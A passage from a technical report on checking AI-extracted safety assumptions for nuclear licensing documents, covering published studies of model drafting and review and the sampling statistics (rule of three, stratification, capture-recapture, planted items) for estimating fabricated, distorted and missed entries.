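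Such inventions are hard to spot because they are true of some other plant. "Emergency core cooling starts automatically" would look normal to an engineer who had spent a career on water-cooled reactors, but in a list of assumptions for this reactor, it would credit the design with a protection it doesn't have. A reviewer would need the source documents or familiarity with this design to recognise the error.

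The analysts also complained that the chapter contained few numbers and lacked critical information about the facility. Some values were missing because the engineers had not finalised them, and others because they were in tables and figures that the retrieval software could not process. The model may also have failed to use some information it received, but the analysts' comments do not show which gaps had which cause. Anyone who repeats such a test for assumptions should separate the causes, because each needs a different remedy. A team can ask the designers for a missing value and convert an unread table, but if the model overlooks text it was given, it may need different instructions or a replacement.

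Some faults came from unfinished software. The chapter contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the AI agents, partly because a length limit had cut their discussions short. A feature for checking the whole document was not working. These faults are easy to spot, unlike a wrong leak rate.

Despite all this, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50 percent of the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the saving "demonstrated", but they report neither how long it took to write the same chapter by hand nor how long it took to correct the AI's version. The estimate may be right for writing, where an imperfect draft still provides a structure, but it does not apply to a list of assumptions, where most of the remaining work is finding errors and omissions.

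### The Everstar demonstration

A second drafting test used the same generic reactor design. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a tool from Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about one day. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which took part in the project, said a team would typically need four to six weeks. An expert reviewer judged the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that still needs work.

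Experts had written instructions for each step, which required the tool to cite its sources and check its own output. The tool still had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs between 280 and 300 °C and must never exceed 350 °C. If a list gives 300 °C as the safety limit, an analyst may underestimate the margin. If it gives 350 °C as the top of the normal range, operators could think they are free to run the plant up to its limit. Both numbers appear in the documents, so a checker can't catch these errors just by searching for the number and has to read what the source says about it.

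The DOE attributed gaps in the chapter to its source documents, which were preliminary and incomplete. That is plausible, but Nuclear News gives no count of errors or omissions to test it against. The article also does not name the language model. The comparison of one day with several weeks leaves out the time experts spent writing the instructions and the time they would need to correct the draft.

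### Reviewing safety arguments

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can criticise safety cases and so help to find weak assumptions in them. It used four published safety and security arguments, for systems such as a pump that delivers painkillers and part of a self-driving car. Each argument is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The researchers tested GPT-4o and three models from the first half of 2025: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models produced 960 reviews over several prompts and repeat runs.

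Two of the arguments contained known faults, including repeated labels and unsupported claims. The models usually found at least half of the repeated labels, but none consistently found them all. All four models also missed some unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 found every repeated label in the pump argument in one run, but judging it by that run alone would have overstated its reliability. A short conventional program would find all repeated labels every time, so it is a better choice for that task.

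The repeated labels also led Gemini to invent a defect. The pump argument used the label G3 for two claims, one about delivering too much of the drug and one about delivering too little. Only the first lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. A reviewer who acted on this would have asked for evidence that was already in the argument. The models also flagged references to outside documents as faults only because they had not received those documents.

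Reviews tended to be generic when the prompt was a bare request, and detailed instructions improved them. With step-by-step guidance and an example, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, improved from 2.9 to just under 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). However, these scores are the judgement of one researcher, who rated all 960 reviews without an answer key, using guidelines agreed with a second researcher.

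The models also scored the arguments, but in nine of twelve comparisons they agreed no better than chance (multi-rater kappa was negative), and kappa never exceeded 0.15. Kappa probably exaggerates their disagreement because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 5. Even so, a project should not rely on one model's overall score to measure the quality of a safety case.

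### NASA's criticism of the evidence

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write or criticise safety arguments or to translate them into formal logic. Eight of the works tested whether the proposed use was effective, but the researchers concluded that none had shown that it was.

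Four studies tested models on the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. In six, models had to reproduce arguments or objections that people had already written. In one of these, a model had to find objections to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and its objections fully matched more than half of those written by people. The examples in these tests came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have repeated what they had already seen. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of the material that real certification requires.

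The same objections apply to the later study by Yu and colleagues. They used published arguments with at most 76 elements and acknowledge that the models may have seen some of them in training. Everstar's demonstration also used public documents. Models will not have seen a project's confidential documents in training, which is one reason a test on those documents would be more useful than a published score.

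Graydon and Lehman also ask what could be used instead of a language model. If models work by absorbing common patterns of objection, an organisation could give people a checklist of those patterns. For finding assumptions, the obvious alternatives are a keyword search and an engineer with a checklist. Neither Idaho study compared the AI with these alternatives, so their results cannot show how much it added.

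One of Graydon and Lehman's examples closely resembles the invented meaning of MSLB. They searched Google for safety cases for "PES" (programmable electronic systems). The AI summary expanded the abbreviation as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. Giving the AI the project's glossary would help prevent both mistakes.

### Consistency and drawings in current models

Tests from late 2026 include much stronger models, though none uses engineering documents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell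 to 86 percent. The best result was 92 percent, from a model that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The drop is roughly what scattered mistakes would produce. If a model has a 97 percent chance of being right on each of four independent tries, its chance of getting all four right is 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent. The five best models also got at least one try right in every group. This suggests many of their errors are occasional slips, which a second run has a good chance of catching.

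Occasional errors still matter in a large project. A 3 percent error rate across the 24,000 pieces of text in the example project would mean 720 mishandled pieces. The real rate could be much lower or higher, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and reading a design report is a different task.

Models remain weakest with pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, contains 2,876 items. Eight models all failed on 461 of them, or 16 percent, in each of three runs, so repeating the question or asking another of the eight would not have helped. Those results predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which then ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested. The weak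 areas included reading text in images and following things visually.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes how such failures happen when models work by written reasoning alone. The models missed a larger share of the objects in an image as the number of objects grew. When tracing a path, most went wrong within the first two moves, and none completed a path exactly. When comparing images, they tended to answer that nothing had changed.

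A reader of a piping diagram needs the same skills to count valves, follow a pipe from a tank to a pump, and notice what changed between two revisions. The error rates may not carry over, because engineering drawings use standard symbols and often exist as structured computer files, which might make the task easier for software. But a model that answers "no change" when it cannot detect a difference could leave an outdated assumption in the list unnoticed. Where the original design files exist, ordinary software can compare their contents directly.

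### What has improved and what remains unmeasured

Newer models are clearly better at reporting what a document says. Both newer models in the Idaho comparison got the leak rate right, and the test of figure descriptions in the previous section showed a similar gain over GPT-4o. Completeness has improved less evenly. GPT-5.2 left out a whole safety system in the Idaho comparison. The evidence is weakest on omissions. The patent study measured them carefully, but only for named components and with older models.

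None of these tests measured how many assumptions a current model invents, distorts or misses in a full set of real design documents. None counted dropped conditions separately from wrong numbers or weighted errors by their effect on safety.

The main obstacle to measuring recall is the time it takes to make an answer key. For the example project, engineers would first have to find the assumptions themselves. Two people reading every page independently would need 1,200 hours, plus time to settle their disagreements. Models also change faster than such studies can be done. GPT-4o was due to be removed from the government cloud on 31 March 2026, about a month after Sinha Roy and colleagues reported on it. But once engineers had made an answer key, even for a few hundred pages, they could use it to test each new model, provided they kept it out of the models' training data.

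## Checking the entries for invented or altered content

Without a published error rate, each project has to check its own entries. Software can compare all 2,000 entries in the example list with their cited sources in minutes, which catches the most obvious inventions. An engineer must then read entries against the documents to find subtler errors. This takes much longer, so a team may want to check only a sample, although a sample establishes less than people tend to expect.

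### Automatic checks on every entry

The software first looks up each entry's document and revision in the team's document list and confirms that the cited page exists. It then searches that page for the quoted words. An invented quotation in the seven-day fuel entry would fail this search because the words do not appear in the section on ventilation.

An exact search also rejects some good quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a test on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12 percent matched their source exactly. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently or because the quoted text was in a field that the test did not search. A person should therefore check any entry whose quotation fails to match. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a tool that judges the novelty of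 research papers and automatically downgrades certain judgements when it cannot find the supporting quotation. An assumptions list could likewise mark entries with failed matches "unverified" until someone has checked them.

Accepting approximate matches is riskier. In *EVis+* (2026), which describes a tool for earth scientists, only 24.1 percent of 1,338 quoted passages matched the literature exactly, while another 41.9 percent were at least 90 percent similar. That threshold is too loose for engineering. If "Cooling water at the intake does not exceed 28 °C" becomes "38 °C", only one of 49 characters has changed, so the sentences are 98 percent similar. Deleting "not" instead would leave them about 92 percent similar. The software should ignore differences in capitalization, spacing and line breaks, but require the same words and digits. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, each fragment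 should appear in the source, in order, and a person should read the omitted text.

Ordinary text search is the right tool for checking entries for invented or altered content. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether AI models notice when a legal citation points to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught 55.5 percent of these errors and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5 percent. When GPT-5 missed an error in an example with a quotation, the quoted text was absent from the cited page 92 percent of the time, so a text search could have caught it.

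The software also compares numbers and units. Every number in the reworded statement should appear in the copied text or follow from it by a unit conversion that the software does itself. Converting an intake limit of 28 °C to 82.4 °F is correct, but changing a pump flow from litres per second to litres per minute without converting the number makes it wrong by a factor of 60.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes checks on 76 fields that language models filled in from test records. A program then used some of these fields to decide how hard to shake a satellite part. The software rejected any value without an explicit unit and never substituted a default. It also checked that values were physically plausible, compared the answers of two models, and compared the text with the measurement files. These checks stopped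 all 17 errors in the fields the program used, some real and some planted by the researchers. Without the checks, 16 of the 17 would have gone through.

An assumptions list is harder to check this way. Wu and colleagues knew in advance which 76 fields to expect, and they had measurement files to compare with the text. Many assumptions have no second record to compare with. The software should use one where it exists, such as an equipment database that gives each pump's flow.

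### A true quotation can still mislead

Finding the quoted words in a document does not show that they support the entry, as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes about its own quotation test. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by having 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. For nearly all the rest, the quotation supported only some points of the claim.

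Many of the claims were probably true. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the share of claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1 percent. But a reader who saw only the original quotations could not have told which claims were true.

Entries for assumptions are also prone to the opposite fault, in which the quotation supports the entry but stops too soon. If the standby pump entry quotes only the words before the staffing condition, it passes every automatic check, and even a judge who compared it with its quotation would pass it. The same can happen when a report quotes an old assumption in order to reject it, as in "Earlier analyses assumed that intake water does not exceed 28 °C. This is no longer valid." An entry based only on the first sentence is false, even though the quotation is genuine.

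*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for medical devices, treats automatic checks as aids that cannot prove an entry correct. An engineer has to open the source and read the text around the quotation, including table headings, footnotes and any definitions the passage relies on.

### Written rules for the engineer

The team should write its pass and fail rules before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to excuse a borderline entry once it threatens the whole list. Zhang and colleagues and Gangopadhyay and colleagues both grade support as full or direct, partial, absent or contradicted. For an assumptions list, only full support should count as a pass. The rules might look like this:

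| What the engineer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The source states the assumption with the same values, conditions and scope | Pass |
| The source has a condition, exception or time limit that the entry omits | Fail, distorted |
| A number, unit or direction differs, such as "at least" for "at most" | Fail, distorted |
| The source mentions the assumption only to reject or replace it | Fail, distorted |
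| Nothing in the project's documents supports the entry | Fail, fabricated |
| The content is right but the page is wrong | Location error, counted separately |
| The engineer cannot find or read the source | Fail until somebody resolves it |

The engineer records each verdict with a short reason. For the Idaho test, Sinha Roy and colleagues planned to have experts score the AI's document against a checklist, excluding anyone who had worked on the human-written version. By the same logic, the person who wrote the tool's instructions should not judge its entries.

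### Drawing the sample

After correcting the errors found by the automatic checks, the team freezes the list and numbers the entries from 1 to 2,000. A program draws 100 different numbers at random, and the team saves the program's settings so that someone else can repeat the draw. Nobody may replace a drawn entry with one that is easier to check.

Every entry must have the same chance of selection. The same condition underlies the *Guideline for Sampling in the Commercial-Grade Item Acceptance Process* (1999), which EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, wrote for nuclear plants that buy ordinary commercial parts. An engineer who picks entries by hand tends to choose familiar systems and clear documents, where the tool probably made fewer mistakes. Finding no errors in a hundred entries chosen that way does not support any numerical claim about the other 1,900. Hand-picked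 checks are still useful for following up a suspicion, but the team should count them separately.

### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose that a share p of the entries is bad, meaning fabricated or distorted. A randomly chosen entry is good with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent checks all find good entries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the entries contained invented or altered content, 100 checks would all pass with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so a clean sample would be strong evidence against an error rate that high. If only 1 percent did, the probability would be about 37 percent, so a clean sample would not rule out that rate.

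The upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 checks this gives 2.95 percent. Taking logarithms provides a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

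The 95 percent confidence means that if the true error rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 percent of random samples would contain no bad entries. It does not mean that 95 percent of the entries are good, or that the error rate is probably near 3 percent. The true rate could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the engineer recognises every bad entry in the sample, but people sometimes miss them.

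The formula treats each check as a draw from an endless supply of entries, whereas the real list has 2,000 and the engineer checks none of them twice. To correct for this, imagine dropping the bad entries into the list one at a time after the program has chosen its 100 numbers. The first lands among the unchecked entries with probability 1,900/2,000, the second with probability 1,899/1,999, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all D bad entries is the product of D such fractions:

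(1,900/2,000) × (1,899/1,999) × (1,898/1,998) × …

If 57 of the 2,000 entries are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 5.1 percent chance of containing none of them. With 58 bad entries, the chance is 4.9 percent. At a 5 percent cutoff, a clean sample is therefore compatible with up to 57 bad entries, or 2.85 percent of the list. All of them would be among the 1,900 unchecked entries, where the rate would be 3.0 percent. Darby (2010) makes the same point in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* about nuclear weapons that inspectors remove for testing and never return to the stockpile.

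The table gives the results for samples of different sizes from the same list, when every check passes.

| Entries checked | Rule of three | Exact bound, endless supply | Most bad entries possible among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 114 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 57 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 28 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4 |

The size of the sample matters far more than the share of the list it covers. Checking 10 percent of everything is common, but EPRI warns that this may give too little assurance on small lots and more than necessary on large ones. After ten clean checks on a list of 100, the upper bound on bad entries is 24 percent. On the list of 2,000, a clean 10 percent sample lowers that bound to 1.4 percent.

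The same arithmetic applies to tests of the checking software. Wu and colleagues' checks stopped all 17 errors, but that result is compatible with missing up to 16 percent of errors. Even that bound would hold only if the 17 were a random sample of the errors that occur in practice, and the researchers planted some of them.

### One bad entry in the sample

If one of the 100 entries fails, the bound comes from the probability of finding no more than one bad entry:

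(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7 percent. After correcting for the list's size of 2,000, up to 91 entries could be bad, including the one the engineer found. Without that correction, two failures raise the bound to 6.2 percent and five raise it to 10.2 percent. In the earlier illustration, where 100 of the 2,000 entries were bad, the expected number of failures is five.

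A small random sample is unlikely to catch a single serious error. If exactly one of the 2,000 entries is fabricated, a random sample of 100 has a 5 percent chance of including it. The engineer would have to check 1,900 entries to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Even if 40 entries were fabricated, as in the earlier illustration, about one sample in eight would contain none of them.

### Lessons from acceptance sampling

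Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, traces the method to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. NIST stresses that the main purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept the batch, or "lot", rather than to estimate its quality.

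The strictest common rule accepts a lot only if the sample has no defects. It protects the buyer but rejects many fairly good lots. A list of 2,000 entries, 20 of them bad, would fail 64 percent of the time with a sample of 100. A team that adopts this rule should expect failures and plan time for them.

EPRI uses this rule in its plans for nuclear parts. It recommends considering its "tightened" plan when an item has high safety significance. For lots of more than 225 parts, that plan requires 49 checks. If all 49 are clean, the upper bound on the defect rate is still almost 6 percent. EPRI can accept this partly because sampling is only one of several protections. Plants also screen their suppliers, test parts after installation and inspect them during maintenance. Many assumptions get no such later test. For example, nobody can test an assumed maximum flood level before a flood happens.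 EPRI's sample sizes would therefore protect an assumptions list less than they protect a batch of switches.

### Errors that cluster

AI errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across documents. A badly scanned report might produce dozens of wrong numbers, while a clean one produces none. The formulas still hold if the program picks individual entries at random from the whole list, but not if the engineer saves time by choosing a few documents and checking every entry in them.

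Suppose the 2,000 entries come from 100 documents with 20 entries each, and the tool got every entry wrong in five of the documents, for a total of 100 bad entries. A random sample of 100 entries would miss all the bad ones about 0.5 percent of the time. An engineer who instead picked five documents at random and checked all 100 of their entries would miss all the bad ones 77 percent of the time. Finding no errors in 100 entries therefore supports the 3 percent bound only if the entries were picked individually at random.

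In some manufactured parts, defects cluster, which makes them easier to detect by sampling. EPRI considers that a defect probably affects a large share of the parts if they all come from one production batch, and it normally accepts a single part for a destructive test. Unlike such a batch, an AI-made list comes from thousands of separate pieces of text of varying quality, so one good entry is weak evidence about the next.

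A simple random sample can also leave a risky group almost untested. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 entries come from drawings. A sample of 100 would include about ten of them, and ten clean checks are compatible with 50 bad entries in that group (25 percent). Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If the team checks 60 of the entries from drawings and all are clean, that result is compatible with at most 8 bad entries among the 200. Useful strata include scans, tables, drawings and documents that were hard to convert.

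The team should then weight the results by the size of each stratum. If the engineer finds six bad entries among 60 from drawings and none among 60 from ordinary text, the raw failure rate is 6 in 120, or 5 percent. But drawings supplied only a tenth of the list, so the best estimate is 20 bad entries among the 200 from drawings and none among the other 1,800, or 1 percent overall. The 10 percent rate among entries from drawings still needs attention. Each stratum also has its own upper bound, and to have 95 percent confidence in both bounds together, the team should calculate each at 97.5 percent.

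### When a check fails

The engineer first looks for the cause, using the page image, the converted text and the tool's original output. If the scanning software misread a table, the team should check every entry from that table and probably every entry from similar tables. If the model dropped a condition for no obvious reason, the same fault could affect any entry.

EPRI lists several possible responses to a defect, including another, larger sample, a check of every item in the lot, and an engineering evaluation. A larger sample can show whether the failure was isolated. If 200 more random checks find no failures, the combined result is one failure in 300, and the upper bound falls to about 1.6 percent. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes a stricter practice in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones.

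The team may not correct the failed entry and then report a clean sample, because the correction changes nothing in the 1,900 unchecked entries. The team also may not discard a bad result and draw again. If 60 of the 2,000 entries are bad, a sample of 100 has a 4.4 percent chance of coming out clean, but a team that drew up to five fresh samples would have about a 20 percent chance of getting a clean one. The record should therefore include every sample the team drew.

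### A new model, prompt or revision

*Attribute Sampling Plans* cites a definition of a "lot" as material accumulated under conditions that people consider uniform. A list from a new model or a changed prompt comes from different conditions, even if most of its entries look the same, so it needs its own sample. The engineer's verdict on an individual entry still holds if neither the entry nor its source has changed. The earlier upper bound doesn't carry over, because it concerns unchecked entries, where the new run may have introduced errors.

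A team can change models without knowing it. Wu and colleagues accessed their models through service names that did not refer to a fixed version. For 166 stored answers, they had to infer the version from the date and the supplier's documentation, because the versions both models gave when asked contradicted that documentation. The extraction record should therefore include any version information the service returns.

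When a document is revised, its content hashes show which passages have changed, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues would require experts to review again every item that a change affects. If the team reruns the tool on that document alone, the new entries form a new lot. The earlier bound of 57 possible errors still covers the entries from unchanged documents, but all 57 could be among them.

### Which entries to check in full

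A 3 percent bound may be good enough for entries that help engineers find information in the documents. But every entry that supports a safety claim needs a check against its source, because one invented fuel supply could matter more than 50 misquoted room temperatures.

To find these entries, the team should start from the safety case and trace which assumptions each claim relies on. Sorting by wording is unreliable, because a distorted entry can lose the condition that made it important and so look harmless. The team should fully check any entry it is unsure about.

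Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 entries bear on safety claims, and that each check takes five minutes. The engineer can check all 400 in about 33 hours and a random 100 of the remaining 1,600 in just over eight. If those 100 are clean, at most 45 of the 1,600 could be bad. The engineer may also discover that one of the 100 bears on a safety claim after all, in which case the team should sort the list again. Checking all 2,000 entries would take about 167 hours, far less than the 600 needed to read the documents once, so this is still practical for a team that cannot sort its list with confidence.

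## Looking for what the tool left out

Checking entries, however thoroughly, can't reveal an omission such as the cooling-water note on page 7,212. Chen and Fleming raise the same objection to methods in which a second model reviews a finished answer, since the second model assesses only what the first one wrote.

A team can use four methods to check the documents for anything the tool left out, without rereading all 12,000 pages. Each method can make the list look more complete than it is, for different reasons.

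### Reading random pages without the list

A program draws 540 pages at random from the whole document set. An engineer reads them and writes down every assumption that fits the team's definition, which takes 27 hours at three minutes a page. The engineer works from images of the original pages, because the converted text may be missing a drawing or a footnote. The engineer doesn't see the tool's list, since it would draw attention to the assumptions the tool found.

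*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a similar blind reading for lawyers who use AI to find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. It adds a second pass, in which the reviewers see the software's decisions, reconsider each disagreement and log every change of mind. It also recommends keeping the sample separate from any material used to develop the tool. For an assumptions list, that means excluding pages on which the team tested its instructions to the tool.

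Suppose the tool's list has 90 entries from these 540 pages, the engineer finds 80 assumptions, and 72 appear in both lists. The estimate of recall is the share of the engineer's assumptions that the tool also found:

72 ÷ 80 = 90 percent

Eighty assumptions is a small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 81.2 to 95.6 percent. If all 2,000 entries in the full list are correct and different, the documents state about 2,000 ÷ 0.90 = 2,222 assumptions, so about 220 are missing. Across the interval, the number missing ranges from about 90 to about 460. The estimated total of 2,222 replaces the hypothetical 2,500 in the earlier illustration.

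A narrower interval takes more reading than people expect. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a sample must contain 385 relevant documents, so the full sample may have to be many times larger. Ahmadia and colleagues report that lawyers commonly believe 385 documents in total are enough. In the example, finding 385 assumptions would take about 2,600 pages and 130 hours. That is the worst case, in which recall is near 50 percent. If recall is near 90 percent, about 140 assumptions would be enough, which would take 950 pages and 47 hours.

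The interval also depends on the tool finding or missing each assumption independently, but one badly scanned table can make it miss several at once. In an extreme case, the 80 assumptions might be on 20 pages, four to a page, with the tool catching all four or none. The engineer would then have 20 independent observations instead of 80. Recall would still be 90 percent, or 18 pages out of 20, but the interval would widen to between 68 and 99 percent, and the number of missing assumptions could be from 25 to 930.

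Bootstrapping shows how much clustering matters in a particular sample. A program draws 540 pages from the sample with replacement, so that some pages appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates recall. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the new interval.

An engineer should also decide, under a written rule, when two differently worded statements are the same assumption. *HiddenLens* required a word-overlap score of at least 0.4 and lists among its threats to validity that correct assumptions can fail this test because they use different words. Accepting a false match is a worse error in a safety review. For example, the standby pump entry without its staffing condition shares most of its words with the source, but it should count as a miss.

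The eight assumptions that only the engineer found can also show where the tool tends to miss them. If five were in notes under tables, the team can check every table note in the project. It then needs a new sample, because the first can no longer show how well the tool works on pages nobody has examined.

### Estimating what both searches missed

The engineer is not a perfect searcher either, and missed 18 of the tool's 90 entries. Some assumptions have probably escaped both. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals they never catch. They trap some, mark and release them, trap again, and see how many of the second catch carry marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. With two searches, the estimate is

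Total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Here that gives 80 × 90 ÷ 72 = 100 assumptions in the sampled pages. The two searches found 98 between them, so the formula puts two beyond the reach of both:

| | Engineer found | Engineer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool found | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Tool missed | 8 | 2 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The result again gives 90 percent recall (90 out of 100) because it is the same calculation rearranged. Dividing 90 by (80 × 90 ÷ 72) always gives 72 ÷ 80, so the match is not independent support for the recall estimate. Both versions depend on the engineer being no worse at finding the assumptions the tool missed than at finding the rest.

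That condition rarely holds, because some assumptions are hard for anyone to find. Suppose the 540 pages contain 120 assumptions. The searches perform as in the table on 100 ordinary ones, but neither finds the other 20, which are hidden in drawings or worded too indirectly. The counts are still 90, 80 and 72, so the formula still gives 100. True recall is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. The full list would be missing about 670 assumptions, well above the range of 90 to 460.

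The size of the error depends on how closely the two searches' successes go together. If p is the tool's average chance of finding an assumption, q is the engineer's, and c is the covariance between the two chances across assumptions, then

Estimated total ≈ true total × pq ÷ (pq + c)

In the example, p is 0.75, q is 0.667 and c is 0.1, so the estimate is 120 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 100. When c is positive, the estimate is too low. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not reduce this error.

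Tests on software inspections suggest that the error matters in practice. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* used data from actual inspections and found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. A tool and one engineer would count as only two inspectors. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used real requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

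Fabricated entries are one cause of overestimates. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, describes the equivalent in ecology. An error in reading an animal's genetic sample creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again, which raises the count of marked animals but not the overlap. If nine of the tool's 90 entries were fabricated, the correct calculation would be 80 × 81 ÷ 72, or 90 assumptions instead of 100. The engineer should therefore use the second pass to determine which of the 18 entries that only the tool found are real.

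The method works best when the two searches differ as much as possible. A second run of the same model is a poor choice, since Chen and Fleming soon stopped finding many new components when they repeated their queries. An engineer who works through the plant system by system, looking up each pump and tank, is more likely to find what a page-by-page search missed. For a team with only two searches, 220 missing assumptions is better read as a probable minimum than as a best estimate.

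### Planting assumptions

The team can also test the tool on planted assumptions. Someone who did not write the tool's instructions adds 30 invented assumptions to a copy of the documents, some in ordinary paragraphs and others in table notes, drawings and scans. The team runs the tool on the copy and counts how many of the 30 it lists. The copy and its output must stay out of the project's records, because an invented flood level could otherwise end up in the real register.

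If the tool finds all 30 planted assumptions, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, by the exact bound for a clean sample. At that rate, a list of 2,000 correct entries would be missing 210 assumptions. The bound applies only if the planted assumptions are as hard to find as the real ones, and people who invent test sentences tend to write clear ones.

Spreading the planted items thinly can also make the tool look better than it is. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in code. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94 percent of the flaws when each file had one, 54 percent when each had five, and 46 percent when each had nine. Almost all the flaws it reported were real, so checking its reports would not have revealed that it was missing others. The models are old, and code differs from a design report, but a page of calculation inputs might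 hold nine assumptions. Some of the planted items should therefore go on pages that are already crowded.

Planting items is most useful as a quick test of the tool. If the tool misses every item planted in a scanned table, the team learns within an hour that something is wrong with how it reads scans.

### Alstom's test against past projects

Instead of planting items, the team can run the tool on the documents of a finished project and check how much of that project's register it reproduces. This has the advantage of using real text, but the register contains only what people found the first time. It may also include assumptions that came from meetings and appear in no document, which the tool could not have found.

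*LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, by Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues, describes a similar experiment at the train manufacturer Alstom, which looked for links between requirements and tests rather than for assumptions. Railway signalling standards expect every safety requirement to have a test that verifies it, and engineers record these links in a table. The researchers gave a language model each possible pair of a requirement and a test, and asked whether the test covered the requirement fully, partly or not at all. They checked its answers against tables that engineers had already validated on past projects.

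The researchers treated missed links as the most important measure, because a missing link can let a problem go unnoticed until late in a project. The main test project had 66 requirements and 34 tests, which make 2,244 possible pairs, and the validated table linked 178 of them.

| Instructions to the model | Runs | Missed links | Share of all 2,244 pairs | Share of the 178 links | Links not in the table |
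|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 105–115 | 4.7–5.1% | 59–65% | 84–99 |
| With definitions and examples | 3 | 69–75 | 3.1–3.3% | 39–42% | 389–408 |

Mariotti and colleagues report missed links as a share of all pairs, and describe the result, about 5 percent, as low. But most pairs have no link, so a tool that found no links would score only 7.9 percent. The model missed about six in ten of the links that existed. With the detailed instructions, it missed about four in ten, but it produced four times as many links that were not in the table and took four times as long to run. Across five projects, the model missed between 24 and 63 percent of the links. Anyone who receives an omission rate from a supplier should ask whether it is a share of all pairs or of the links that exist.

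The ten repeat runs tested consistency, and the number of missed links varied so little that the researchers judged the results stable. One run is a fair guide to the next, but the model consistently missed most of the links. The study gives only totals, so it is unclear whether the model missed the same links every time. Pooling the runs would recover many of the missed links if they differed from run to run, but running the tool again would not help if they were the same. A team that repeats its own search should save the list of links from each run as well as the count.

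Some of the extra links may be real. Mariotti and colleagues warn that peer review of these tables can lead to systematic errors, so the answer key may have gaps. They don't name the model, and a current one might do much better.

### Sampling the passages the tool passed over

Lawyers have long had to show that a software search did not miss too many relevant documents. In the "elusion test", they draw a random sample from the documents the software rejected and count how many are relevant. Elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

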